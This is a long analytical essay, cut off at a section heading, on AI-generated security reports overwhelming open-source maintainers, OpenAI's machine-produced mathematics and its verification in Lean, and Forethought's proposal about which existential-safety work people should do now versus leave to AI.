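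Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. It has used its Claude models, mainly Mythos Preview, to search open-source software for vulnerabilities, and it keeps a public count of what happened to the ones it found. The May figures below come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and from a copy of the count that Openwall (2026) posted. The November figures come from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026).

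| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates maintainers received about 150 of these reports a week and patched about 23. At that patching rate they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The situation is probably somewhat better than this, since Anthropic misses some patches and some reports don't need one. Still, the backlog tripled in under six months.

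Most of the findings seem to be real bugs. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2%. That rate may not hold for the reports maintainers receive, because 3,225 of the 5,087 were sent without such a review, in some cases at the maintainers' request. The firms also confirm bugs that are real but not worth fixing. At curl, five findings from Mythos Preview turned out to be one vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false alarms.

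That example comes from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), a check of Anthropic's records from September. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. He found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same flaws. He also found 421 patches on Anthropic's dashboard but only 202 in the detailed ledger meant to support it. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) had already objected that outsiders had to take the company's data on trust. The totals therefore deserve some caution, and Claude's severity ratings deserve more. The low share of patches isn't really in dispute, since Anthropic itself reports it and says that human triage limits how fast it can disclose flaws.

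Anthropic said in May that high- and critical-severity bugs took an average of two weeks to fix. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 it had reported, and the average presumably excludes the unpatched bugs.

### What defenders had arranged in advance

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release and in April 2026 gave about 50 partners early access through Project Glasswing, so they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* presented this as help for maintainers who already had too many pull requests and security reports.

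Early access helped most where the people with the model also owned the code. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. Anthropic reports that businesses using a publicly available Claude model on their own software patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It attributes the difference from open source largely to companies fixing their own code. Open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers, some of whom asked Anthropic to slow down. The lead over attackers helped them less because they couldn't patch fast enough to use it.

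In March the Linux Foundation also announced $12.5 million in grants from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and others, partly to help maintainers with security reports. The grants have had little visible effect so far. In July curl still had to close its inbox, and in October Stenberg listed more than two dozen overloaded projects, including the Linux kernel and Python. It takes a long time to learn a project's code well enough to judge a report on it, so the money would have helped more if it had come a few years earlier.

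Other projects changed their rules. In a Linux Foundation survey described by Zorz, about a third of the 234 contributors and maintainers said their project formally allows AI-assisted contributions, and one in ten said it bans them. They judged about one pull request in four to be low-quality or AI-generated. The Linux kernel project asks contributors to disclose AI help in an "Assisted-by" line. Like arXiv's disclosure rule, this helps reviewers know what to look out for but doesn't reduce the number of submissions. Google went further and stopped accepting reports to its reward programme for open-source vulnerabilities on 1 October, at least until early 2027. That reduces the volume but may also turn away someone with a serious finding.

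The most promising results come from companies that check their own findings before reporting them to maintainers. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft scanned six open-source projects with AI, which flagged 9,791 possible problems. Software removed duplicates and sorted the rest, security specialists checked what remained, and maintainers received 99 private reports, each with a proposed fix. By 15 November they had fixed 55, according to Centrum.cz. OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme also works with maintainers on tested patches, and they have accepted 458 of 661, according to 24-ore's *Raportet e sigurisë të krijuara me AI po mbingarkojnë mirëmbajtësit e programeve*.

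Maintainers fixed 56% of what GitHub and Microsoft sent them, compared with 12% of what Anthropic had sent by November. The pilot was small and the companies chose the 99 carefully, so the gap exaggerates the benefit. Even so, this approach is the one most worth copying, because it restores some of the friction in reporting bugs by making whoever runs the easy scan responsible for the harder work of checking the results.

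But it doesn't create more people who can check. Anthropic hired six security firms, and by November they had reviewed only about one in six of its findings. Stenberg expects the reports to slow eventually, because many of these bugs are old and each project has a limited number of old bugs. That depends on programmers not adding new bugs faster than before. At the company that He and colleagues studied, programmers were merging about three times as much code, and people reviewed a smaller share of it.

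## Mathematics: machine proofs and the people who must check them

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a suitable formal language. The proof covers every case, whereas a software test shows only that a program works on the cases somebody thought to try. Journal editors and programmers have no verification this strong for their everyday work. In autumn 2026, mathematicians learned how much work it still leaves for people.

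### From one proof to 722 manuscripts

OpenAI announced the first big result on 8 September in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which presents a proof that a smooth fluid flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians had not known for about 90 years whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, allow this. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. Another model then took 17 hours to put the result into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the question as settled. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the $1 million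 prize, had not accepted the proof, and its rules require publication and two years of general acceptance first.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family answers one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of them, by OpenAI's own judgment. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt, whereas the Navier–Stokes proof reportedly used millions of dollars' worth of computing power, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

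Some of the claims are major. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists claimed proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles, and of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers.

About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). With one main result per family, that would be about 156 results checked by computer and 216 unchecked. At two weeks each, one expert would need about nine years to read the unchecked results. The model produced the results with the equivalent of about 650 hours of ChatGPT Pro.

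On 7 October, a day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One contained a sign error that invalidated a construction, and the other two relied on that construction. In June the Oxford computer scientist Leslie Ann Goldberg had warned that errors spread when new results build on faulty ones. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but that figure depends on how many of the papers anyone has read closely, so it is not an error rate.

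So far, mathematicians have more often said what they expect of the results than given firm judgments. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) collected several of their views in late November. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but with some errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the proofs that have no Lean version. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University found some texts so badly written that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, in Chile, was more positive about how the papers he looked at cited other people's work.

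OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. It published proofs of two but withheld the third, a 1,147-page argument about another Millennium problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of Yang–Mills theory in physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced the argument is correct before releasing it. Until then, other mathematicians cannot check it.

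### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs which people or machines write in its language. Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is even if it equals some whole number added to itself. In Lean, the statement and its proof could look like this, where ∃ means "there is":

```
theorem even_sum (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = k + k) (hb : ∃ m, b = m + m) :
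    ∃ n, a + b = n + n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines state that if two whole numbers, a and b, are each a whole number added to itself, then so is a + b. The last three lines are the proof. They introduce k and m, where a = k + k and b = m + m, and use k + m as the number that gives a + b when added to itself. The command `omega`, which handles routine arithmetic, then shows that a + b equals (k + m) + (k + m).

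Lean expands these commands into much smaller steps and passes them to its kernel, a small program that accepts a step only if it follows from a definition, a rule of logic or a theorem that the kernel has already accepted. If the proof had used k instead of k + m, Lean would have reported an error.

Only the kernel has to be correct. `omega` may have bugs and an AI model may write nonsense, but a sound kernel will reject any false step from either. The kernel is also short enough for people to inspect, and programmers have written independent versions of it to compare results. A thousand-page proof goes through the same procedure as the one above.

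In February, OpenAI had an internal model attempt ten research-level problems from the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) warned at the time that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. When a result has a good Lean proof, experts no longer have to check the argument line by line.

### What a checked proof leaves open

The kernel cannot check whether the definition of "even" matches its intended meaning. If a typing mistake turned k + k into k throughout the definition, every number would count as even, the theorem would be trivial, and Lean would accept a proof of it. Somebody would notice the mistake in a six-line example, but a research theorem can depend on pages of new definitions.

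One way to reduce this risk is to put the statement alone in a challenge file, with the proof left blank. A program called comparator then checks that the long proof establishes exactly that statement and adds no assumptions. Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems checks submissions this way. People still have to read the statement and its definitions, but they may be able to skip hundreds of pages of argument.

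To learn from a proof, mathematicians have to follow its argument, and for that they need a readable paper. The Navier–Stokes proof has one, but *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, finds that it doesn't match the Lean code. One lemma, a smaller result used to prove the main one, makes a stronger claim in the paper than in the code, so Lean's check doesn't cover the paper's version. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true, but mathematicians who study the paper to find out why may be studying an argument that nobody has checked.

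Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show whether the result is new or worth having. Several mathematicians told Scientific American they suspect that the model sets some of its own problems, because some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI did not respond when the magazine asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the number of problems solved is a poor measure of how much the model has added to mathematics. Michael Douglas of Harvard does not share these doubts, and considers the October release more important than the Navier–Stokes proof.

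Experts do not always check mathematics properly, so perfect checking is an unfair standard of comparison. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems for testing AI models. Mathematicians wrote each problem with a definite answer, such as a number, and software compares the model's answer with theirs. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Some of those errors may not have affected the recorded answers, but where a recorded answer is wrong, the software marks a correct answer as wrong. If only a fifth of the recorded answers had been wrong, a model that solved every problem would have scored about 80%.

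Specialists wrote those problems knowing that others would use their answers to measure progress. If their work needed that much correction, human referees checking 216 unfamiliar proofs would miss errors too. An answer key is also a weaker check than a Lean proof because a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning.

### The library that volunteers built

The example about even numbers is short because addition is built into Lean. A theorem about fluids needs definitions of derivatives, integrals and spaces of functions, along with thousands of known facts about them. Most of these are in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean. Problems for the leaderboard should be ones that people can state mostly with Mathlib's existing definitions, plus perhaps a page of extra setup. Without Mathlib, someone would first have to write the definitions, and someone else would have to check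 them.

Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. In 2017, a small group of mathematicians and computer scientists started Mathlib to put as much of pure mathematics as they could into one consistent library. By May 2025 it held more than 210,000 theorems and 100,000 definitions. Several hundred people had contributed, most as volunteers, and experienced contributors reviewed each addition.

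Few of the people who built Lean's mathematical library did it to prepare for AI. Some enjoyed the work, some used it in teaching, and some didn't trust the existing literature. In December 2020 Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, asked the Lean community to check a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved, because he wasn't certain of the argument and doubted that anybody else had gone through it in detail. The formal proof took about 18 months. The library was useful long before machines could write proofs in large numbers, so nobody had to justify it with a forecast about AI.

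It also helped that the definition of a prime number doesn't go out of date, so work from 2017 stayed useful. Strangers could contribute safely because the kernel checked their proofs, which left reviewers free to focus on definitions and style. Microsoft paid for much of the early work on the language, and a non-profit took over its development in 2023. Above all, mathematicians already agreed on what counts as a proof.

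That last condition is the hardest for other fields to copy. Programmers come closest, since a proof assistant can also prove that a program meets its specification. But specifications have to change when customers change their minds about what a program should do. Someone writing a memo on rent caps has no formal language in which "this policy is sound" could be stated and proved.

Other fields can still build shared reference material before they urgently need it. Structural biologists did so with the Protein Data Bank, which has collected measured protein shapes since 1971. It later supplied the training data for AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts those shapes. A city could keep its rents, vacancies and past decisions in a machine-readable form, so that software could check the figures in an agent's memo. The check wouldn't settle whether to cap rents, but the senior colleague would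 spend less of her eight hours tracing numbers.

### Credit, refereeing and training

Mathematicians had begun to organise before the autumn. In June, a group of 16 researchers published the Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. It warns that AI produces plausible but unreliable proofs, puts pressure on reviewers and often fails to cite the work it draws on. It also asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, according to The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*. Its advice to governments not to believe the hype about AI's mathematical abilities, reported in The Straits Times' *Mathematicians say ‘don't believe hype’ on AI capabilities*, has held up less well than the rest of the declaration.

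The concern about citation raised in the declaration soon proved justified. In August, OpenAI published ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without proper citation.

The Navier–Stokes proof led to a worse dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on related problems for almost a year, partly with OpenAI's coding tool Codex. According to Buckmaster's account, quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), he asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on their Codex sessions or had access to them. OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training. OpenAI has denied all the allegations, Howlett reported in *OpenAI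 claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, and recognises the pair's priority on a separate problem about the related Euler equations.

OpenAI says it began work on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Such a rumour used to be fairly harmless because a rival needed months or years to act on it, but OpenAI needed less than a week. Mathematicians who talk freely about unfinished work now take a greater risk, and Lean can't help them because it doesn't record where an idea came from.

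The most detailed proposals come from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), a group of nine prominent mathematicians supported by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI had approached some of them about an advisory board, and they set up an independent group instead. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, stresses that members take no payment and can speak freely in public. The group surveyed mathematicians, received more than 600 replies, and published its advice as *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026).

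AGMAI would treat a paper differently depending on whether a human understands it. If a mathematician fully understands the result and takes responsibility for it, the usual rules apply, with a preprint, journal peer review and talks to colleagues. Recent work with Meta's Muse Spark could follow this route. Mathematicians used Muse Spark through an ordinary chat window and co-authored six papers that solved five open problems, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). If nobody understands the result yet, AGMAI wants the lab to do much more before and after publication. OpenAI says it drew on this advice in October, but it followed only part of it.

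| What AGMAI asks of a lab | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI lab controls | Used its own GitHub repository, with a public record of corrections |
| Publish the model's name, the prompts, summaries of its reasoning, the time and the cost | Published estimates of computing power and reasoning summaries for 10 of 372 families, but no model name or prompts |
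| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Supplied Lean proofs for about 42% of main results and promised more |
| Explain how it chose the problems and how many it failed to solve | Gave the number attempted, but did not publish the unsolved problems |
| Fund human understanding through existing non-profits | Promised to pay for workshops, conferences and special programmes |

The repository is the most excusable of these failings, because under arXiv's cap of two new papers a month, one submitter would need 30 years to post the remaining 719. Leaving out the prompts and the unsolved problems is harder to excuse, because publishing them would take OpenAI little effort and would help outsiders judge what the model can do. The Association for Human Mathematics went further than AGMAI and called on mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

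AGMAI's advice makes sense for refereeing because it moves work to whoever can do it most easily. A lab can have its model search the literature, rewrite a proof in ordinary mathematical style and formalise it before a referee spends an hour on it. The same principle worked in GitHub and Microsoft's pilot with bug reports. Journals would still need referees at the end, and the proposals include little about how to find or pay them.

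They are even vaguer about training. The Leiden Declaration says that the harm falls disproportionately on students and early-career mathematicians, and AGMAI calls for labs to pay for human understanding without directing it. But doctoral students have traditionally learned by solving open problems that were hard enough to publish and small enough to finish, and problems of that size are probably the most exposed to a model that needs three hours for each. Workshops on machine proofs can teach students to follow an argument, but they would still need another way to learn how to come up with their own.

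## The Forethought proposal: which work to do now and which to leave to machines

Lean's mathematical library prepared mathematics for AI largely by accident. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue that people should do this kind of preparation on purpose. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how the world should handle advanced AI. The proposal concerns existential risks, which threaten to kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt consider rapid AI progress the greatest source of such risks, but they also expect AI to do a growing share of the work of reducing them, and probably most of it at some point. They think people in the field should plan their own work around that.

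### Which tools, and how to get them sooner

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want three groups of tools. The first helps people see what is coming, and includes forecasting systems and automatic fact-checkers. The second helps people reach agreements. Software could search for a deal that suits rival AI companies or countries, or carry out arms inspections without being able to leak unrelated information. The third addresses particular dangers, and includes AI that monitors for new pathogens, improves computer security, or does research on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. They warn that tools for reaching agreements could also do harm, for example by helping a small group take power or an extortionist make a threat believable.

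Companies will build many of these tools anyway once the technology allows, so outsiders may speed up the most profitable ones by only weeks or months. They might speed up less profitable ones by many months or even years. A few months could matter if a defence then arrives before the danger it addresses. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave defenders such a head start, though it mainly helped those who could patch quickly.

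The proposal has four ways to speed up a tool:

- Collect the data that a model needs to learn the task, and write tests that grade how well it does. For a field of research, the data could include working notes and conversations as well as finished papers.
- Build scaffolding, the software around a model that splits a job into steps and gives the model tools.
- Persuade the people who control computing power, the chips and machine time that AI runs on, to spend some of it on the tool. OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety research is a commitment of this kind.
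- Remove obstacles that have little to do with AI, such as a clumsy interface, a lack of trust, or an institution that isn't ready to use the tool.

Scaffolding is the riskiest of these investments because the next model may not need it. Good data stays useful for longer. In Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt note that deep learning made earlier translation software obsolete, and they recommend datasets over improvements that fit only one model.

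### Work that was never affordable before

Abundant cognition would also allow work that nobody could afford to pay people to do. Suppose ten countries negotiating limits on AI have 50 draft agreements to consider. They can form 1,013 coalitions of two or more countries, so judging how each coalition would view each draft would take about 50,000 assessments. At an hour each, one analyst would need 25 years. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that AI could make these assessments and point negotiators towards the most promising drafts.

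The proposal gives three other examples. A contact-tracing app could use detailed information about each person to give them individual advice on infection. A knowledge base could trace what each new piece of information changes and flag any strategy that needs rethinking. The third is a different way to train AI. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in whatever direction improves its score. With enough AI labour, AI could first assess how several possible adjustments would affect the model's alignment, and then choose among them.

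All of these still contain a slow step. People have to install the app and trust it with their movements, and a negotiator with good drafts still has to persuade her own government. The training example looks the most doubtful because it needs AI that can tell which adjustment is safer, and that is close to what alignment researchers are trying to find out.

Some current work will also lose its value because machines will soon do it equally well at little cost. If that work can wait, the proposal is that people work on something else in the meantime.

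### Getting ready, and how many people it should take

To prepare for automation, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt advise people to pick tasks that come up often, have clear inputs and outputs, and are within reach of AI, then adopt standard templates, document how they do the work, and save examples of good results. The city government from the memo example could keep each draft together with the senior colleague's corrections. This would take her a few minutes per memo, and the city could later use the collection to train or test a model. The safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn has written a detailed plan for automating AI safety work.

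The proposal also covers preparation beyond files and templates. People can develop deep expertise in a field that will be worth automating, get experience with the newest tools, or seek agreement from those who control money, computing power or rules.

In March 2025 Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt thought that perhaps 30% of the people working on existential risk should already focus on all this. They thought it could easily make sense for more than half to work on related projects by the time the tools are "a big deal". They give three reasons. Someone who improves a tool can direct far more labour than their own, few people were doing this work, and newcomers can each build something different, whereas people who go into politics compete for a small number of influential positions.

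These are good reasons for a large number, but no calculation leads from them to 30%. The second also gets weaker as people follow the advice. The figure depends, too, on who is counted. In a field of 1,000 people, it would be easy to find 300 who document their work with automation in mind, but much harder to justify moving 300 into building software.

### An older argument about timing

Philosophers were discussing which work to do first long before AI could do any of it. In July 2014, the philosopher Toby Ord published *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. It cites a survey from around that time in which the median expert put the chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040 at 50%.

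Ord's reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years on one safety problem may discover that the danger lay elsewhere, that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that later tools make it much easier. He thought direct work on a specific risk in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

Other work is more valuable the earlier it happens. Correcting a field's direction early prevents years of wasted effort. Education is useful in all the years that follow. New members of a movement bring in others, and Ord guessed that one early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred later hours of work. He also considered starting early on research that has to go through many stages in order, but he was least sure about this case because examples from business suggested a head start of only a couple of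 years. He recommended spending about a decade mainly on setting direction and building capacity, and doing more of the direct research afterwards.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave a reason to do more of the direct work early. Suppose a danger will arrive either in three years, after people have put 1,000 hours into preventing it, or in 20 years, after 100,000 hours, and that the value of an extra hour is inversely proportional to the hours already worked. An extra hour is then worth 100 times as much in the early case, so even a 5% chance of the early case matters more than a 95% chance of the late one. Ord accepted this in a postscript and said the effect could be large.

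AI strengthens Cotton-Barratt's argument. If machines add millions of hours of research later, one more human hour now will add little to that total, so it will matter mainly if the danger comes before the machines can help.

Ord's decade is now over, and he has revised his advice. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), he gives 2038 as his median date for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. His 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. He sees about a one in five chance that such AI arrives within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. He wants governments to hedge more against early arrival, but he suspects that people already working on AI risk give too little attention to slow projects, such as founding a research field or training students. In an interview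 with Wiblin, he agreed that work aimed at early AI has the advantages of being more concrete and more neglected.

The 80% covers only the chance that the book comes out too late. A model might also write an equally good book before 2031, well before AI transforms the world, in which case the author's five years would have added little.

### A rough test for doing a task now or waiting

None of these writers gives a formula for choosing between two tasks. The formula below is only an illustration with invented numbers, but it makes the trade-off easier to see.

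Let V be the value of the finished task and h the hours it takes a person. Let p be the chance that machines will do it well in time, and E the extra gain from having it early. Someone who does the task now gets V + E. Someone who waits gets V only if the machines manage it, which is worth pV on average. Subtract one from the other and divide by the hours:

value per hour of doing it now = (E + (1 − p)V) / h

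Suppose a small safety organisation has 100 hours to spend on one of two projects. The first is a survey of everything published on one kind of safety test. The survey is worth 100 and having it early adds 5, but machines will very probably write a good one in time, so p is 0.9. The second is negotiating with a ministry over how outside researchers may use its data. An agreement is worth 60 and having it early adds 10, but p is 0.3, because officials want to deal with people they know.

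| Task | V | p | E | h | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the survey | 100 | 0.9 | 5 | 100 | 0.15 |
| Negotiate the agreement | 60 | 0.3 | 10 | 100 | 0.52 |

The agreement is more than three times as good a use of the hours, even though the finished survey is worth more. But if p for the survey were below 0.53, the organisation should write the survey instead, and sensible people could easily disagree by that much about what machines will do.

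"Well" and "in time" both matter. A regulator who needs a survey next month can't wait for the models of 2028. Work that nobody has time to check, such as many of OpenAI's proofs that lack a Lean version, shouldn't count as done well.

The formula also leaves out the nearsightedness Ord describes, which would reduce V for any task that may turn out not to matter. It treats p as fixed too, although much of the Forethought proposal is about raising p. Suppose 100 hours of collecting examples raised p from 0.5 to 0.6 for ten other tasks, each worth 100, that nobody would otherwise do by hand. The gain would be 100, or 1 per hour, a higher rate than for either task in the table.

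That gain disappears if a company was about to collect the same examples, or if AI will soon make collecting them trivial. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge this problem, but reply that the market may need a year or two to catch up, and that people can choose to work on tools that companies have little reason to build.

### Problems that will not wait for better AI

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) respond to a broader argument for waiting. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Some people who expect the same conclude that only alignment matters now, because humanity loses control if it fails, and otherwise superintelligent AI, far more capable than any person, can solve every other problem.

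MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. If AI will soon transform the search for new drugs, searching harder by hand today has limited value. They say much the same about preparing for nanotechnology, though they would like a few people to develop expertise in it.

But some problems arrive before the AI that could solve them. A group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country, and any better AI would then belong to that group. Some opportunities also expire. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. The United States and China might both agree now to share the benefits of superintelligence, because each would prefer a guaranteed 20% to a 20% chance of everything, but once one of them has won, it has no reason to sign.

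Other work takes people a long time. Treaties take years to negotiate, politicians serve fixed terms, and decision-makers need time to learn a subject. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century running ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. Open-source maintainers had a milder version of this problem when grants arrived too late to train more people.

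MacAskill and Moorhouse see this as a reason to fix procurement rules and train public servants now. When they wrote, British and American civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the best publicly available models. Doing this work early affects when officials can get help from AI and whether they trust it.

In the formula, p is low for all these tasks however good AI becomes, because the AI comes too late or somebody has to consent. This limits the advice to wait, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would probably accept that limit, since their list already includes expertise and buy-in. But the agreement between the two papers is not independent support for either, because Forethought published them three days apart, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt thank MacAskill, Moorhouse and Ord for comments and conversations.

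### What if people are slow to use AI?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a sudden explosion. In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they argue that AI will have profound effects in the way electricity did, gradually and through many human decisions. A review in Jotwell, where legal scholars discuss recent work, explains their distinction between invention, innovation and diffusion. A better language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool.

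Narayanan and Kapoor think each stage has its own speed limits, which better models do not remove. Air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, despite the enormous costs. Individuals can also be slow to adopt new tools. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, hardly any ChatGPT users had tried them. Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically.

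If they are right, machines will be able to do fewer tasks soon enough to help, so people should leave less work for them. They add that new models, whether impressive or disappointing, are not evidence for or against their view, because it is about how AI is used. The software industry fits their view fairly well, since far more code led to only a few more releases. Mathematics fits less well, because OpenAI could produce hundreds of results without waiting for any institution to change.

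It makes sense to estimate p separately for different kinds of work. It should be high where one researcher or company can use the result immediately, and low where a ministry or profession has to change how it operates. A literature survey for a safety researcher's own use could become obsolete within months, while the negotiations with the ministry may go at about the same pace as before.

The two sides want some of the same things. Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into deployment, which overlaps with Forethought's advice to remove barriers to adoption. They also plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents on benchmarks, into an early warning system for agents that cross important thresholds. Better measurements of this kind would make p easier to estimate.

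### Could useful tools speed up dangerous AI?

Many people in AI safety worry that building useful AI tools will bring powerful AI sooner and leave less time to prepare for it. Forethought thinks this risk depends on the tool. A negotiation tool, for example, has little to do with core AI research. It might add to the excitement that attracts investors, but it would draw talented people away from other AI work, so the net effect is probably very small.

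Automated research is harder to defend because methods that work in one area may help in another. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge this drawback, and would weigh the benefit of having the tool early against how much better prepared the world would be if AI as a whole came later.

That is the right comparison, but the Forethought proposal doesn't estimate either side of it. The comparison matters most for alignment research, one of the proposal's main examples, because an agent that can design and run experiments on a model's honesty can probably run experiments on its coding ability too. Outside groups can worry less about this, since AI companies have strong commercial reasons to automate their own research and far more money to do it. The concern is greater for safety researchers inside those companies, whose colleagues can reuse whatever they build.

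### Who has taken up the ideas

A community organiser in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, has responded directly to the proposal. *Expanding EA's AI builder community* describes how the organiser reread the Forethought article for the third or fifth time before a London conference in 2025, to prepare for a meeting with Vaintrob. The organiser has since started working full-time to find people who can quickly build AI products and test them on users, though one recruiter is still far short of 30% of the field.

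*The Launch Sequence*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, is a much larger programme along similar lines. It has 17 proposed projects, 15 published in August 2025 and the latest in May 2026. Several are about data, such as a database of a million peptides for developing new antibiotics and a plan to release what the US drug regulator knows about failed treatments. Another would create tests that steer AI developers towards national priorities. Seven concern security, including one to automatically rewrite critical open-source code to make it safer.

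*Preparing for Launch*, the introduction to IFP's collection, credits older ideas about developing protective technologies first. The collection is therefore better evidence that several groups had similar ideas than that Forethought persuaded anyone.

IFP also gives a good example of when to wait. In August 2025, proving mathematically that all the software in critical infrastructure is secure would have been extremely expensive, but IFP expected that AI might suddenly make it affordable. It advised governments not to start the proofs early, but to measure progress so they know when to act, and to start speeding up their procurement of new software immediately. OpenAI's Lean version of its Navier–Stokes proof suggests that the cost may be starting to fall. Proving things about old, messy software is a different task from formalizing mathematics, but waiting looks like good advice so far.

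In January 2026 IFP invited more proposals. It offers selected authors $10,000, introductions to funders and help finding a project leader. Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico has said the proposals help guide the American Science Acceleration Project, which aims to make scientific progress ten times faster by 2030. This is the sort of buy-in that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt had in mind, though it isn't evidence that the projects work.

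The best measured results come from GitHub and Microsoft's pilot with bug reports, which supports the claim that AI tools can reduce a specific danger when someone also does the checking. But both companies depend on open-source software and had their own reasons to pay for the work. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's case for moving so many people rests more on tools that companies would neglect, such as those for negotiating and verifying treaties.

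## Hobbhahn's plan for automating AI safety work

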